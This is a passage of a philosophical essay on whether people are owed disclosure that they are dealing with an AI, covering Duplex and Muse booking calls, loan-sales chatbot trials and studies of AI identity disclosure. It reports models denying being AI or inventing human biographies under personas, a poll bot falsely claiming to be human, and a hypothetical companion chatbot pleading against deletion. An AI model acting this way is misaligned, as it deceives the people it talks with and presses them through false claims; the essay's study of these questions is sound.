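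An apology is harder to delegate. Strawson holds that someone who asks for forgiveness admits that his attitude deserved resentment and gives up that attitude. Darwall holds that he makes himself answerable to the person he wronged. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a chatbot can do neither, because it has no beliefs or intentions and cannot resolve to behave differently. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A company can still apologise through a chatbot if its managers have accepted that they were at fault. But if nobody at the company has heard of the complaint, the customer may forgive someone who does not exist. A call-centre worker who reads an apology from a script may feel little remorse, but he can understand what he is apologising for.

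Asking about tomorrow's weather is different, because almost all the value is in the forecast. Baier points out that when we ask strangers for directions in a foreign city, we trust them not to mislead us, so even that exchange involves a little good will. Someone who gets the same correct directions from an AI loses only an occasion to be grateful to a stranger, and that loss is too small to give her a claim to know that she is dealing with an AI.

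### Whether treating a chatbot as an equal is degrading

On the trust test, a person who receives no recognition from an AI misses something she wanted. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that by treating a chatbot as an equal she also offends her own dignity. The paper builds on Darwall's view that a person's dignity involves her authority to make claims on others and hold them to account. Respecting someone in this sense means accepting that they have the same authority over you, which requires that each of you can recognise the other's authority. Chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities for this, but they imitate human language so well that people slip into treating them as equals. A user who does so grants authority to something that cannot recognise hers, and so fails to show the respect she owes herself.

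The objection applies to complaining to a chatbot or asking it for personal advice. A person who complains wants the other party to acknowledge that she has been wronged, and a person who asks for personal advice often wants someone to take her situation seriously. Asking a chatbot about the weather in Oslo is innocent, because the user treats it as a source of information.

The argument applies even to users who know they are talking to an AI and regard the conversation as make-believe, because it is about how people behave, not what they believe. Van der Rijt and his co-authors compare these users to Romans faced with Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula reportedly planned to make consul. A senator who deferred to Incitatus would have demeaned himself even though he knew it was a horse.

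If this is right, disclosure gives users a chance to avoid the problem, though it does not solve it. A user who has not been told she is dealing with an AI cannot choose to keep her distance. It would also be odd to accuse her of lacking self-respect for treating her counterpart as she should treat a human being, and the fault would lie with whoever led her to do so.

The comparison with Incitatus is less convincing than it first seems, because the senator's humiliation comes mainly from Caligula, who has the power to make him bow. A child who serves tea to a teddy bear and asks its opinion of the cake does not demean herself. Chatbots resemble the horse most when a company gives its customers no other way to complain, so a woman who wants her money back has to plead with a machine. This is a good reason to object to how the company treats her, but it does not show that she would degrade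 herself by talking to a chatbot about her day for fun.

The premise about reciprocity also supports less than the argument needs. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that partners in a conversation owe each other respect as a matter of fairness. Someone who talks to us without caring whether what he says is true can make us feel small, and we can do the same to him. Current language models cannot suffer this harm, so we do not owe them this respect, though some users feel pressure to be polite to them. But that doesn't make it wrong to respect them anyway, and nobody thinks less of people who apologise to a baby for waking it.

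A more radical objection is that respect need not depend on reciprocity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that we could respect an AI, whatever its inner states, by giving proper weight to the status and role that a society has assigned it. For example, a driver might respect an automated traffic system's authority to close a lane. This shows that some forms of respect for machines are not degrading, but it hardly helps the person who wants an apology, because giving a chatbot the role of apologising would not make it sorry.

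Miyahara and Shimizu offer a milder criticism in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*. They discuss Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and that Google should consider its "personal well-being", as its output had requested. A compassionate person would normally listen to such a request. But virtue also requires practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for, and they think that responding sincerely to a chatbot just because it uses the right words takes compassion too far. A wise person would question her first impression and consider what she is dealing with. This gives a better reason for disclosure than the dignity argument does, because she can hardly make that judgment if someone has hidden from her that she is dealing with an AI.

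### Whether trust in a company is enough

One reply to the trust account is that people who seem to trust an AI really trust the people behind it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers who built it and the officials who maintain it. If so, it might not matter that the counterpart is an AI, as long as its principal deserves trust.

Nickel thinks this account must be incomplete. When a driver turns the key, she relies on the ignition to fire, and Honda's employees don't fire it for her. He argues that we can trust machines directly, meaning that we feel entitled to their performance. That is why people get angry at a computer that fails to print the last chapter of a dissertation. If they had merely predicted that it would print, they would only be puzzled. But Nickel does not think the computer owes anyone a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust adds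 that most philosophers would accept talk of trusting institutions or AI only if such trust shares important features with trust between people.

The reply works well for commitments a company can keep. It can pay the refund, protect the customer's data and correct a wrong answer, and she can hold it to account if it doesn't. But when a company runs a million conversations a day, no one there knows that one of its users has lost her father. Its staff may sincerely wish users well, but they cannot be moved by the thought that she is counting on them tonight. Nickel's kind of trust doesn't help her either, since she can be entitled to a well-written answer even if no one cares how she is.

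### Strangers and borrowed good will

Another reply is that many everyday exchanges need only reliance, not trust. The restaurant owner counts on the party of four to turn up. If they don't, she can resent them because they knew she was holding a table, but it makes little difference whether a person or an AI made the call. Strawson says that we demand some degree of good will even from "chance parties" to a transaction. Cogley accepts that morality requires such good will but thinks that trust is more selective and fits best in relationships such as friendship and parenting. On his view, the owner can expect a caller to be decent without trusting them.

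But strangers also use one another's good will. For his main example, Cogley imagines the fraudster Bernard Madoff telling a woman that a wonderful investment will fall through unless she contributes. Madoff expects her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her, so he meets Karen Jones's condition for trust, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed if she refused. Cogley concludes that trusting someone also requires believing that we are entitled to rely on her good will, and Madoff knows that he is not entitled to rely on the woman's.

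The buyer of the van was in a similar position if he had his AI sound anxious in order to get a discount. He relied on the owner's kindness towards a nervous person, but he had no right to that kindness because there was no nervous person. Two strangers may need only reliance from each other, but that does not excuse one of them for using an AI to exploit the other's sympathy.

### If an AI had feelings

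The trust test's answer depends on what AI systems can do, so it would change if they could care about people or had moral standing, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake. If an AI that felt sorry for the restaurant owner sent her a message of comfort, she could not complain that nobody cared, though she might still want to know that no human had written it.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, expected that people would soon have reason to disagree about whether AI systems were sentient. Experts generally agreed at the time that existing systems were not sentient in any meaningful way, but on some leading theories of consciousness, a sentient machine might not be far off. He imagines a man, Sam, who is attached to a companion chatbot, Joy. Sam loses his job and can no longer afford the subscription. When he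 tells Joy, she seems terrified and says that deletion would be death. Sam may owe Joy a real sacrifice if she is sentient, but otherwise he could upend his life for nothing.

Schwitzgebel proposes that designers avoid creating AI systems whose moral standing is unclear, though only as a default, because following this rule strictly could hold back valuable research. He also proposes that they design every system so that ordinary users respond to it with the emotions its actual moral standing warrants. A chatbot without feelings should therefore say that it has none, and a company that misleads users about this, even through negligence, might have to compensate them for the time or money they sacrificed.

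An AI with no feelings breaks the second rule if it passes as human, because it invites users to treat it with the concern they owe other people. But telling users that it is an AI may not be enough to satisfy the rule. Sam has always known that Joy is an AI, yet he does not know whether cancelling his subscription would end a life.

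## A booking call made by Google Duplex

At its annual developer conference in May 2018, Google played recordings of a computer system called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* how the system worked. Google had trained it on anonymised phone calls for a few narrow tasks, such as making appointments, and it could not hold a general conversation. It handed over to a human operator when it detected that it could not complete a task. The people who answered the calls seemed unaware that the caller was a machine, and the NZ Herald reported that one of them called it "sir".

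Duplex also said "hmm" and "uh". Leviathan and Matias explained that these sounds smoothed the joins between different pieces of speech and filled the pauses while the system was processing. People in Google's user studies found conversations with these sounds more familiar and natural. The two engineers called transparency important and promised to experiment with "the right approach", but they did not say that Duplex would tell people it was an AI.

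The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). She objected that the assistant had pretended to be human and had added the hesitations to deceive the person on the other end while the audience cheered. Within days Google promised a product "with disclosure built-in" (*Google's AI phone calling software will not pretend to be human*, The Irish News, 2018).

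By late June, when Google let reporters try the system, it began one call by saying "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, describes that demonstration. Google did not keep its promise consistently at first. The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018) reported that November on a recorded call in which Duplex asked a restaurant for a table and never identified itself as automated. By 2025, Google was saying that each of its calls opened with an announcement that an automated system was calling for a user, according to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*

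Google is no longer the only company whose AI phones restaurants. Since November 2026, paying subscribers in the United States have been able to have Meta's assistant Muse call businesses for them (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). That month Dave Strauss, who co-owns the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, described a call from a very realistic voice that seemed slightly off. When he asked whether it was a bot, it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process" (Faisal, 2026, *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*). Meta had just launched Muse in Britain, but nobody has confirmed that the caller was Muse (Kowalski, 2026, *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch*).

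### Why it might not matter

A restaurant worker who takes a booking wants to fill a table, and an AI's booking fills it as well as a person's. *Do You Need to Know You Are Speaking With a Robot?*, a post on the Canadian legal website Slaw, asks why a business needs to know it is dealing with a machine if it could not reasonably refuse to sell the machine's owner something it normally sells. The post also says the resulting contract would probably be enforceable in most places.

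The consent and trust accounts largely support this view. The worker's choice matches her intention, because she meant to reserve a table and did. The diners can keep the promise to turn up, whoever made it for them. The restaurant may even gain customers. Oren Dobronsky, whose restaurant hosted Google's demonstration, took no online bookings and told Nakashima he feared some customers never called because of the hassle.

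Slaw's argument that a worker should not refuse the booking does not show that she has no use for knowing that the caller is an AI. She might accept the booking but handle it differently. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains that Google's caller, now part of its Gemini assistant, cannot give a card number or pay a deposit over the phone, and can accept a different time only if the diner's instructions allow it. A worker who knew this would ask at once for the diner's own phone number.

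When a restaurant asks for a deposit, the worker taking the booking needs to know what the caller has authority to agree to. A human secretary might have no authority to pay one either. If the caller says that it can't pay and that the diner will ring back, the worker can do her job without learning that it is an AI. This is the best argument that AI status is immaterial to a booking, because the caller can separately tell her whatever she needs for her decision.

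### Why it might matter

Telling a worker that the call is being recorded is separate from telling her that the caller is an AI. In Nakashima's account, a reporter playing a restaurant employee did not object to the automated caller but asked what would happen if they did not want to be recorded. Duplex offered a call back on an unrecorded line, and a human operator rang within minutes to finish the booking. The same objection would apply to a human caller who was recording. According to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, Duplex mentioned recording only in American states that required it. In other states, a worker could learn that she was talking to a machine but not that she was being recorded, even if she would have objected only to the recording.

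Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, raised a related complaint in Marketplace's *Should a machine have to tell you if it's a machine?* He said that companies were improving their products by using other people's time and energy without those people knowing. Leviathan and Matias had written that when Duplex learned a new task, experienced operators monitored its live calls and corrected it until it performed well enough. A receptionist who patiently repeated herself on such a call was helping to train a commercial system, though she had agreed only to take a booking. This is a real objection on the consent account, but only if the company learns something from the call.

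The worker's courtesy matters less, since most of it is habit. Strauss's call better shows what a person can miss. He argued with the caller and told it never to ring again, but found this unsatisfying because it did not argue back. This is to be expected on Darwall's account of demands, since a demand is addressed to someone who can accept that he is answerable. Strauss knew he was complaining to a machine, but someone who didn't know might have thought she had made her point to the customer.

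Strauss also wanted to be free to refuse such calls. Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at UNSW Canberra, defended this freedom in *Google's Duplex should come with a caveat, says artificial intelligence expert* (2018), arguing that if the system identifies itself, the person who answers can decide whether to continue. Dougherty lets each person decide what counts as a deal-breaker, so on that view Strauss's refusal needs no further justification. The materiality test is more demanding, and dislike of machines alone would not satisfy it.

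A restaurant could have a financial reason, however. Another article in The Verge, from the month of the demonstration, raised the concern that people would find it easier to keep rescheduling or not turn up if they had never spoken to the worker who took the booking. A diner who spends a few minutes phoning a restaurant also gives some evidence that he means to come, but an AI saves him that time. According to Kowalski, Meta's help page gives a limit of 20 Muse calls a day, which is enough for one undecided diner to hold tables at many restaurants.

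If AI bookings led to more empty tables, a reasonable worker would consider whether the caller was an AI, perhaps by asking the diner to confirm. But Leviathan and Matias predicted that AI bookings would lead to fewer empty tables, because an automated service could remind people of their bookings and make them easy to cancel. A restaurant could also protect itself by asking every caller for a deposit, without knowing which ones were AIs.

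If Duplex announces that it is an AI and the restaurant hangs up, a diner who relies on it, such as a deaf person, could be left without a table. Leviathan and Matias expected Duplex to help people with impaired hearing and people who do not speak the local language. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, asks whether an AI call might count as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that a British service has to make so that disabled people can use it. Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, summarises a TechCrunch report that many businesses hang up on AI callers.

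This is a stronger argument against announcements than the claim that silence harms nobody. But concealment would help the deaf diner only by hiding a fact that might lead the worker to choose differently. The caller could instead say that it is an AI calling for someone who cannot use the phone. The diner would lose a little privacy, and some workers would still hang up. Those workers would be treating the diner unfairly, which is a reason to change how restaurants answer such calls.

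### The hesitations

Tufekci objected both that the caller didn't disclose it was an AI and that somebody had chosen to make it hesitate like a person. "We're not trying to trick people," Scott Huffman, the Google vice president in charge of engineering for the assistant, told reporters. He played them an early prototype with a stilted voice and explained that people had felt uncomfortable and hung up. Each time the team made the voice more natural, more calls succeeded.

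People may have stayed on the line because a natural rhythm made the conversation easier to follow, or because they no longer noticed that they were talking to a machine. In the first case, the hesitations would have helped people understand the call, much as clear pronunciation does, but in the second they would have kept people from choosing to hang up on a machine, as they had been doing. Metcalf suspected the second and asked whether the product was more effective because it was deceptive. Google's success rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the same changes made the voice both easier to talk to and harder to recognise as a machine's.

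The difference matters less once the caller says that it is automated. Scientific American's columnist concluded that nobody could then complain of deception, even though Duplex kept its "ums". He is right as long as the worker hears and understands the announcement. One of the openings that Nakashima quotes begins, "Hi I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client." In a noisy dining room, that could easily sound like a person describing her job. The next sentence did describe the call as "automated", but a company that uses a humanlike voice should make the announcement at least as noticeable as the voice's hesitations.

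### Announcing, answering or neither

Companies could require an AI to say that it is an AI at the start of every call, require it to answer truthfully when someone asks, or accept no duty to disclose.

Even someone who thinks it doesn't matter to a booking whether the caller is an AI has reason to reject the third rule, though the rule follows naturally from that view. A contributor to the website of the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, once answered a phone poll from a cheerful woman's voice and after several questions asked whether she was a bot. She laughed and said, "No, of course not!" When the contributor asked whether she had been doing polls for a long time, the voice gave the same laugh and the same answer. The contributor felt "a bit deceived", though their first instinct was that people didn't need to be told they were talking to a machine.

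These reactions are consistent because the writer had asked. A company cannot say that its use of an AI is too trivial to mention when answering takes one word. If it lies, it does so to stop the person who asked from acting on the answer. The serious options are therefore to disclose the AI without being asked or to answer truthfully when asked.

Gausen and colleagues defend the second rule, which they call "disclosure by design". They propose that developers build it into the model, so that the model always says plainly that it is an AI when someone asks directly. A business can leave a label off its website, but it should not be able to remove this behaviour from a model it buys access to.

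The researchers distinguish an AI's identity from its role, so it can stay in character as a tutor until a student asks whether it is human. It must then say that it is an AI, even in the middle of a game, but it may offer to resume the game afterwards. This spares users who enjoy role-play constant reminders. The researchers considered giving people a standard phrase that would always make an AI reveal itself, but rejected it because it would mainly protect those who had heard of it, and anyone who wanted to disable it would know exactly what to target.

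### Whether AIs answer truthfully

Gausen and colleagues tested how far existing models met this standard. They asked each model 20 differently worded questions about identity under 35 sets of instructions and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 text cases per model. For speech, six synthetic voices read the questions, for a total of 42,000 cases per model. They tested six models in text and two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, in speech as well.

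With plain instructions to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AIs almost every time, although EVI did so much less often. When the instructions gave the model a human name, age and sex, the rate fell below 50% for most of the text models. It fell further when the instructions also told the model to stay in character. Under instructions to conceal that they were AIs, all the text models disclosed it in less than 1.5% of cases. The researchers counted vague answers as failures, so the models did not necessarily claim to be human in all the other cases. But a vague answer, such as a joke, still doesn't tell a worker who asks directly whether the caller is an AI.

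The results for speech were less consistent. GPT-4o disclosed more often when people spoke to it than when they typed, while EVI's rate was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Adding an instruction always to disclose when asked helped in some conditions, but the rate stayed below 25% when the model was also instructed to conceal what it was. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the test used only single questions in English, so the exact rates may not hold today. The results still show that a model's honesty about being an AI in its developer's own chat window is poor evidence that it will be honest when a business has given it a name and a job.

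*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) found a similar gap with less direct questions. Diep told 16 models with publicly available weights to act as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician. The models then answered four questions about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired their knowledge. With neutral instructions, they acknowledged being AIs in at least 99.8% of answers. When given a profession, they did so in 36.2% of answers on average, ranging from 60.1% for the financial adviser to 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. On the first question, models acting as neurosurgeons acknowledged being AIs only 3.8% of the time. One described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

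The models could admit to being AI more often while keeping the role. In a second experiment, Diep told the models playing neurosurgeons to answer honestly if anyone asked about their "true nature", and the disclosure rate rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%. Larger models were not reliably more likely to disclose than smaller ones. The low rates partly reflect obedience, because Diep's instructions gave the models a human career. But it makes little difference to the person asking whether a false biography comes from the model's own tendencies or from its instructions.

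Developers can also publish this as a rule. The constitution Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 says that Claude should never deny being an AI when someone asks directly and sincerely. The word "sincerely" serves much the same purpose as Gausen and colleagues' line between identity and role, because a player who asks a fictional sea captain whether he is human may only want the story to continue. It also requires the model to judge what the person wants, which is harder when it has only one short question to go on.

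### People who have no reason to ask

Strauss asked because the voice seemed slightly off. As voices improve, fewer people will have a reason to ask, so a rule that depends on their asking will protect fewer of them. Gausen and colleagues accept that their proposal cannot directly help someone who never thinks to ask, and they suggest that public campaigns could encourage people to do so. But a worker who takes fifty bookings a day would then have to question all fifty callers to find the few AIs. Most of the callers would perhaps be human, and some would be offended. If AIs announced themselves instead, each announcement would take a couple of seconds, and workers would not need to question human callers.

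People who become suspicious may also ask only indirectly whether they are talking to an AI. The ACLU contributor planned to test future callers by mentioning a dog and asking whether they had one too, which is a natural way to check without being rude. Yet Gausen and colleagues list "How many cats do you have?" among the questions that require no disclosure, because it only implies that the AI is human. This makes sense in role-play, where such questions are part of the fun. On an ordinary phone call, though, an AI that invents a dog can remove a person's doubts before she asks directly. The rule there should at least forbid an AI to answer with made-up details of a human life.

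On a routine booking call, an AI can wait until the worker asks before saying that it is an AI, as long as it does nothing to seem human, does not record her without telling her and leaves her no worse off than a human caller would. She then loses very little by not asking. But Duplex was designed to sound human, and its hesitations removed the clues that might have made her ask. A company that does this cannot fairly rely on her to ask, and should have its AI say that it is an AI at the start of the call.

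## A sales call that reveals it comes from a chatbot

A restaurant that takes a booking from an AI still fills its table. Someone who answers a sales call has more to lose, because the caller wants her money and may get it partly by being pleasant to her. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment on such calls. Sales fell by about four fifths when the caller began by saying that it was a chatbot. Marchegiani cites this result in her argument that hiding an AI undermines people's autonomy. But the result could simply mean that many people dislike machines, and the restaurant owner's dislike of them did not by itself give her a claim to know that she was dealing with one.

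### The loan calls

The experiment took place at an online financial company in Asia that wanted borrowers to renew their loans. According to Leeuwis's *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, a summary for marketers, these customers had good credit scores and had paid eleven of their twelve monthly instalments. The caller offered them a special deal open for only 24 hours. The company had trained the chatbot on recordings from its call centre and tuned the pitch, tone and speed of its female voice, and 97% of customers did not recognise it as a machine.

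The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to six groups. Workers from the bottom fifth of the company's performance rankings called one group, and workers from the top fifth called another. The chatbot called the other four. It told the first of these at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, the second after the conversation, and the third after the customer had decided about the loan. It never told the fourth.

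When the chatbot never disclosed that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as the top workers and four times as well as the bottom ones. Disclosure at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Over 56% of the customers who heard it hung up, but purchases were still low after the researchers accounted for this. Disclosure after the decision barely reduced purchases, since the customer had already decided. Leeuwis recommends this timing to businesses. A company that followed the advice could truthfully say that it tells every customer, but the disclosure would rarely affect a sale.

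### Why customers bought less

Luo and colleagues conclude that customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and bought less because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Sisodiya (2025) describes the evidence in a student report, *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset*. The researchers surveyed customers after the calls and used software to measure knowledge and empathy in the recordings. Early disclosure lowered the customers' ratings, and a statistical analysis linked the lower ratings to shorter calls and fewer purchases. But the software rated the undisclosed chatbot as highly as the proficient workers, so Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to a subjective bias against machines rather than a lack of competence.

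That seems fair as far as knowledge is concerned. The calls were highly structured, and the chatbot had the information it needed about one offer. Still, a borrower who had only ever dealt with bad automated phone lines could reasonably expect little from this chatbot, even though she was wrong about it.

Empathy is different, because software can only measure how empathetic a caller sounds. A customer who rates the caller as less empathetic after learning that it is a machine may mean that nobody on the line understands her position or cares what happens to her, and she may well be right. This could also matter in practice, because a human seller who hears that a borrower is worried about money might stop pressing her to take the loan, even if he loses the sale.

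The researchers also measured the chatbot's success by how many loans it renewed. A chatbot could match the best workers because it explains the offer as clearly as they do, or because it is as good at talking people into loans they don't need. We can't tell which from equal sales, and borrowers would have reason to welcome its call only in the first case.

### Later trials

The 80% figure comes from one company, one product and the technology of the late 2010s. Later field studies mostly suggest a smaller effect, although none repeats the experiment with a modern system.

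Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied automated calls offering loads to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the caller said at the start that it was a chatbot. Adding interjections and filler words made them 5.6% more likely to respond and about 10% more likely to say they would accept an order, and it helped even when the chatbot had disclosed what it was. The smaller effect of disclosure here may reflect what the caller was offering as much as any change in how people feel about machines, since a driver who hangs up on a dispatcher may lose a day's work, while a borrower who hangs up on a salesman may lose nothing he wants.

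*Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared human debt collectors with AI callers at a Chinese online lender. The AI had an obviously synthetic voice, yet borrowers were no more likely to hang up on it within ten seconds than on a human. But 21% fewer borrowers promised the AI that they would repay, and those who did were less likely to keep their word. The AI was also worse at handling complicated conversations, so borrowers' recognizing it as a machine cannot explain the whole gap.

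People also buy from chatbots they approach themselves. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment with 44,000 online shoppers who had asked for help before buying. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, according to Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026).

Tannenbaum's trial ran from May to September 2026 and included 20 websites with staffed live chat. Some visitors could chat with the site's staff and others with an AI that said it was an AI. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those with the AI and 11.20% of those with staff went on to buy, book or become a serious sales lead. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells this AI and did not have the statistics independently reviewed. No group chatted with an undisclosed AI, so the trial could not measure the effect of disclosure. Visitors who dislike chatbots could also ignore the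 chat window, whereas Luo's customers had already answered the phone. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with an aversion strong enough to cut sales by four fifths in every setting.

### Changing a decision and justifying the change

Even if the 80% figure held everywhere, it would be a fact about what people do. If disclosure never persuaded anyone to buy, about four in five of the customers who bought from the undisclosed chatbot would have refused had they known it was an AI. If disclosure did persuade a few people, the share is higher, because the fall in sales is a net figure. On Dougherty's view, the caller's being an AI was a deal-breaker for most of these buyers, though many would have rejected the conversation rather than the loan, since they would have hung up before hearing the terms.

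Marchegiani argues that customers who didn't know the caller was a chatbot bought more because they expected the empathy and politeness of a human conversation and so trusted the caller more. The experiment fits this explanation. But her materiality test depends on what a reasonable person would take into account, and the number of people who hung up cannot show that, because people also change their minds for bad reasons.

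Kelley, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Customer Discrimination in the Workplace*, measured the effect of one such reason. They randomly varied whether customers of online sales agents in sub-Saharan Africa saw a male or a female name, without changing how the agents behaved. A female-sounding name led to 50% fewer purchases. J-PAL's *Online Customer Discrimination against Female Workers in Sub-Saharan Africa* adds that the study covered 2,655 conversations and that all six agents were women. If a large effect on sales were enough to make a fact material, the customers who saw a man's name would have had a claim to know that they were dealing with a woman. That is hard to believe, because the agent's sex made no difference to the service they received.

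### Hanging up on an accent

Suppose a borrower hangs up whenever she hears a foreign accent. Her lender's next caller grew up abroad but has lost his accent. He doesn't mention his childhood, and she renews her loan. She would have refused if she had known, but he has not wronged her. She is free to hang up on anyone she likes, but callers don't have to tell her every fact that might make her do so.

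A company could likewise argue that if customers are merely prejudiced against machines, it has no more duty to disclose that it uses a chatbot than to disclose where its staff were born.

The comparison fails in one important respect. A rule that made the man state his birthplace at the start of every call would expose him to insults and lose him sales, and he has a strong claim not to bear that burden. A chatbot has no such claim, at least if it has no feelings or interests, so nobody has to endure contempt to satisfy the customer. Any loss from disclosure falls mainly on the company, though customers may also lose out if they turn down a good offer.

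This removes an objection to telling her, but it doesn't give her a claim to know. A seller could also mention, without burdening anyone, that his office has a blue carpet, but a customer who hates blue carpets would have no grounds for complaint if he didn't. To have a claim, she needs either a right to have her preferences served whatever their merits, or a reason to think that the use of an AI is relevant to the sale.

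### Whether to respect a mistaken preference

The case for respecting her preference, even if it rests on a mistake, is that the money and the attention are hers. A seller has no right to either, so she does not have to give him a good reason for refusing. The seller is also a biased judge of her reasons. If a lender may hide a fact whenever it thinks customers would react foolishly, it will tend to call their reaction foolish when it reduces sales.

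Disclosure may also correct her low opinion of chatbots over time. Luo and colleagues found that customers with previous experience of AI reacted less badly to early disclosure, which suggests that people revise such an opinion when they meet good chatbots. A company that hides its chatbots prevents this, because a customer who enjoys the call will credit a human for it.

However, disclosure may harm the customer. Luo argued in INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) that chatbots save money on labour and so let companies offer products at lower cost. A borrower who hangs up at the word "chatbot" might miss a cheaper loan. The disclosure, though true, can also leave her with a less accurate picture overall if she wrongly infers that the caller won't know the answers to her questions.

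Another objection is that the argument from ownership would require too much disclosure. She also owns the money when she deals with the man who grew up abroad, and if that entitled her to every fact she cares about, he would have to tell her about his childhood.

Her ownership still entitles her to decide whether to buy, so the company must not lie if she asks whether she is talking to a machine. A duty to tell her before she asks needs a further reason, which has to come from how using an AI changes the sale.

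### What a buyer might really want to know

Disclosure matters partly because an AI's time costs the seller much less than a person's. Tannenbaum puts the cost of a conversation at $3.40 with a human and six cents with the AI. A human seller who spends an hour with a customer could have spent it on someone else, and she may feel that she owes him something. He will also give up eventually. An AI can keep talking for as long as she stays on the line, and call again tomorrow, at almost no expense. A customer who knows this has good reason to end the call herself, without feeling guilty about the time she has taken.

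Warmth is a weaker reason, because human sellers also follow scripts and are often friendly for the sake of a sale. The customer needs to know that the friendliness has a purpose, whoever is speaking. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared disclosing that a speaker is an AI with disclosing its purpose, though in political persuasion rather than sales. A chatbot argued for a policy with 1,500 British adults. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among those who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a label identifying it as an AI. Among those who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points. But 98% of the people who saw no label already knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information, though it might have added a great deal for Luo's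 customers.

Telling shoppers about a commercial motive may do less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that secretly promoted a fifth of the titles. Of these shoppers, 61.2% picked a promoted book, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that listed promoted books near the top. When the researchers warned shoppers and marked the promoted books "Sponsored", 55.5% still picked one, and the drop from 61.2% was small enough to be chance. Perhaps a one-word label is easier to ignore than the chatbot's actual instructions. On a cold call from a lender, though, the motive is usually obvious, so spelling it out would add little.

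Customers may also reveal too much about themselves. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people opened up somewhat more to a chatbot with a human name and introduction. Xu and colleagues likewise found that drivers told the dispatcher more when it used filler words. As with Duplex's recordings, telling the buyer what information the lender keeps and how it will use it would serve her better than "I'm an AI." A customer who takes that statement as a warning about her data may wrongly relax when a person calls.

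A customer who knows the caller is a chatbot also knows there is nobody to feel embarrassed in front of. Many people find it awkward to refuse a friendly caller, to ask for the third time what the interest rate is, or to admit that they can't afford something. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that people mind less when a machine, rather than a person, sees them do wrong, and suggest this may be one reason borrowers break promises to an AI. In debt collection, embarrassment at least pushes people to pay what they owe, but a customer on a sales call owes the seller nothing, so it only pushes her towards a purchase she might not want.

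This is a good reason for her to know that the caller is an AI, and it doesn't depend on prejudice or a mistake about what AI can do. Luo and colleagues tested perceived knowledge and empathy, so their results don't show how many customers this reason influenced. No narrower disclosure could replace telling her that the caller is an AI, because a caller that says there is nobody on the line to offend has already said that it is not human.

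She also needs to know before she agrees. When Salvi and colleagues told shoppers afterwards which books the chatbot had been promoting, and let them swap their book for a dollar, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points. If borrowers are as reluctant to reverse a choice, a lender that tells them only after they agree will keep most of the sales it made because they found it hard to refuse.

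## Bargaining and cooperating with an AI

A customer on a sales call can usually only accept or refuse the lender's terms, but people who bargain set the terms together, and each may keep some information private. The restaurant owner would not have told the buyer the lowest price she would take for her van, and she did not expect him to say how much he could afford. If bargaining allows that much secrecy, the buyer might ask why he should have to reveal that an AI was haggling for him.

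### What bargainers may hide

A person's reservation price is the worst price she would accept. If a seller reveals hers and the buyer keeps his to himself, he can offer her exactly that. Hardly anyone thinks she must volunteer it, and many think she may lie about it. Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, discusses a seller who says that $90,000 is the lowest price he will take for his house when he would settle for $80,000. Carson argues that this usually isn't a lie, because both sides have given up the ordinary assurance that such statements are true.

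In 1968, Albert Carr made the best-known case for bluffing in business. In the passages collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he compares business to poker, where a player may bluff even a friend who holds a good hand, and nobody thinks worse of the player for it. Carr held that business likewise has the ethics of a game, which differ from those of religion.

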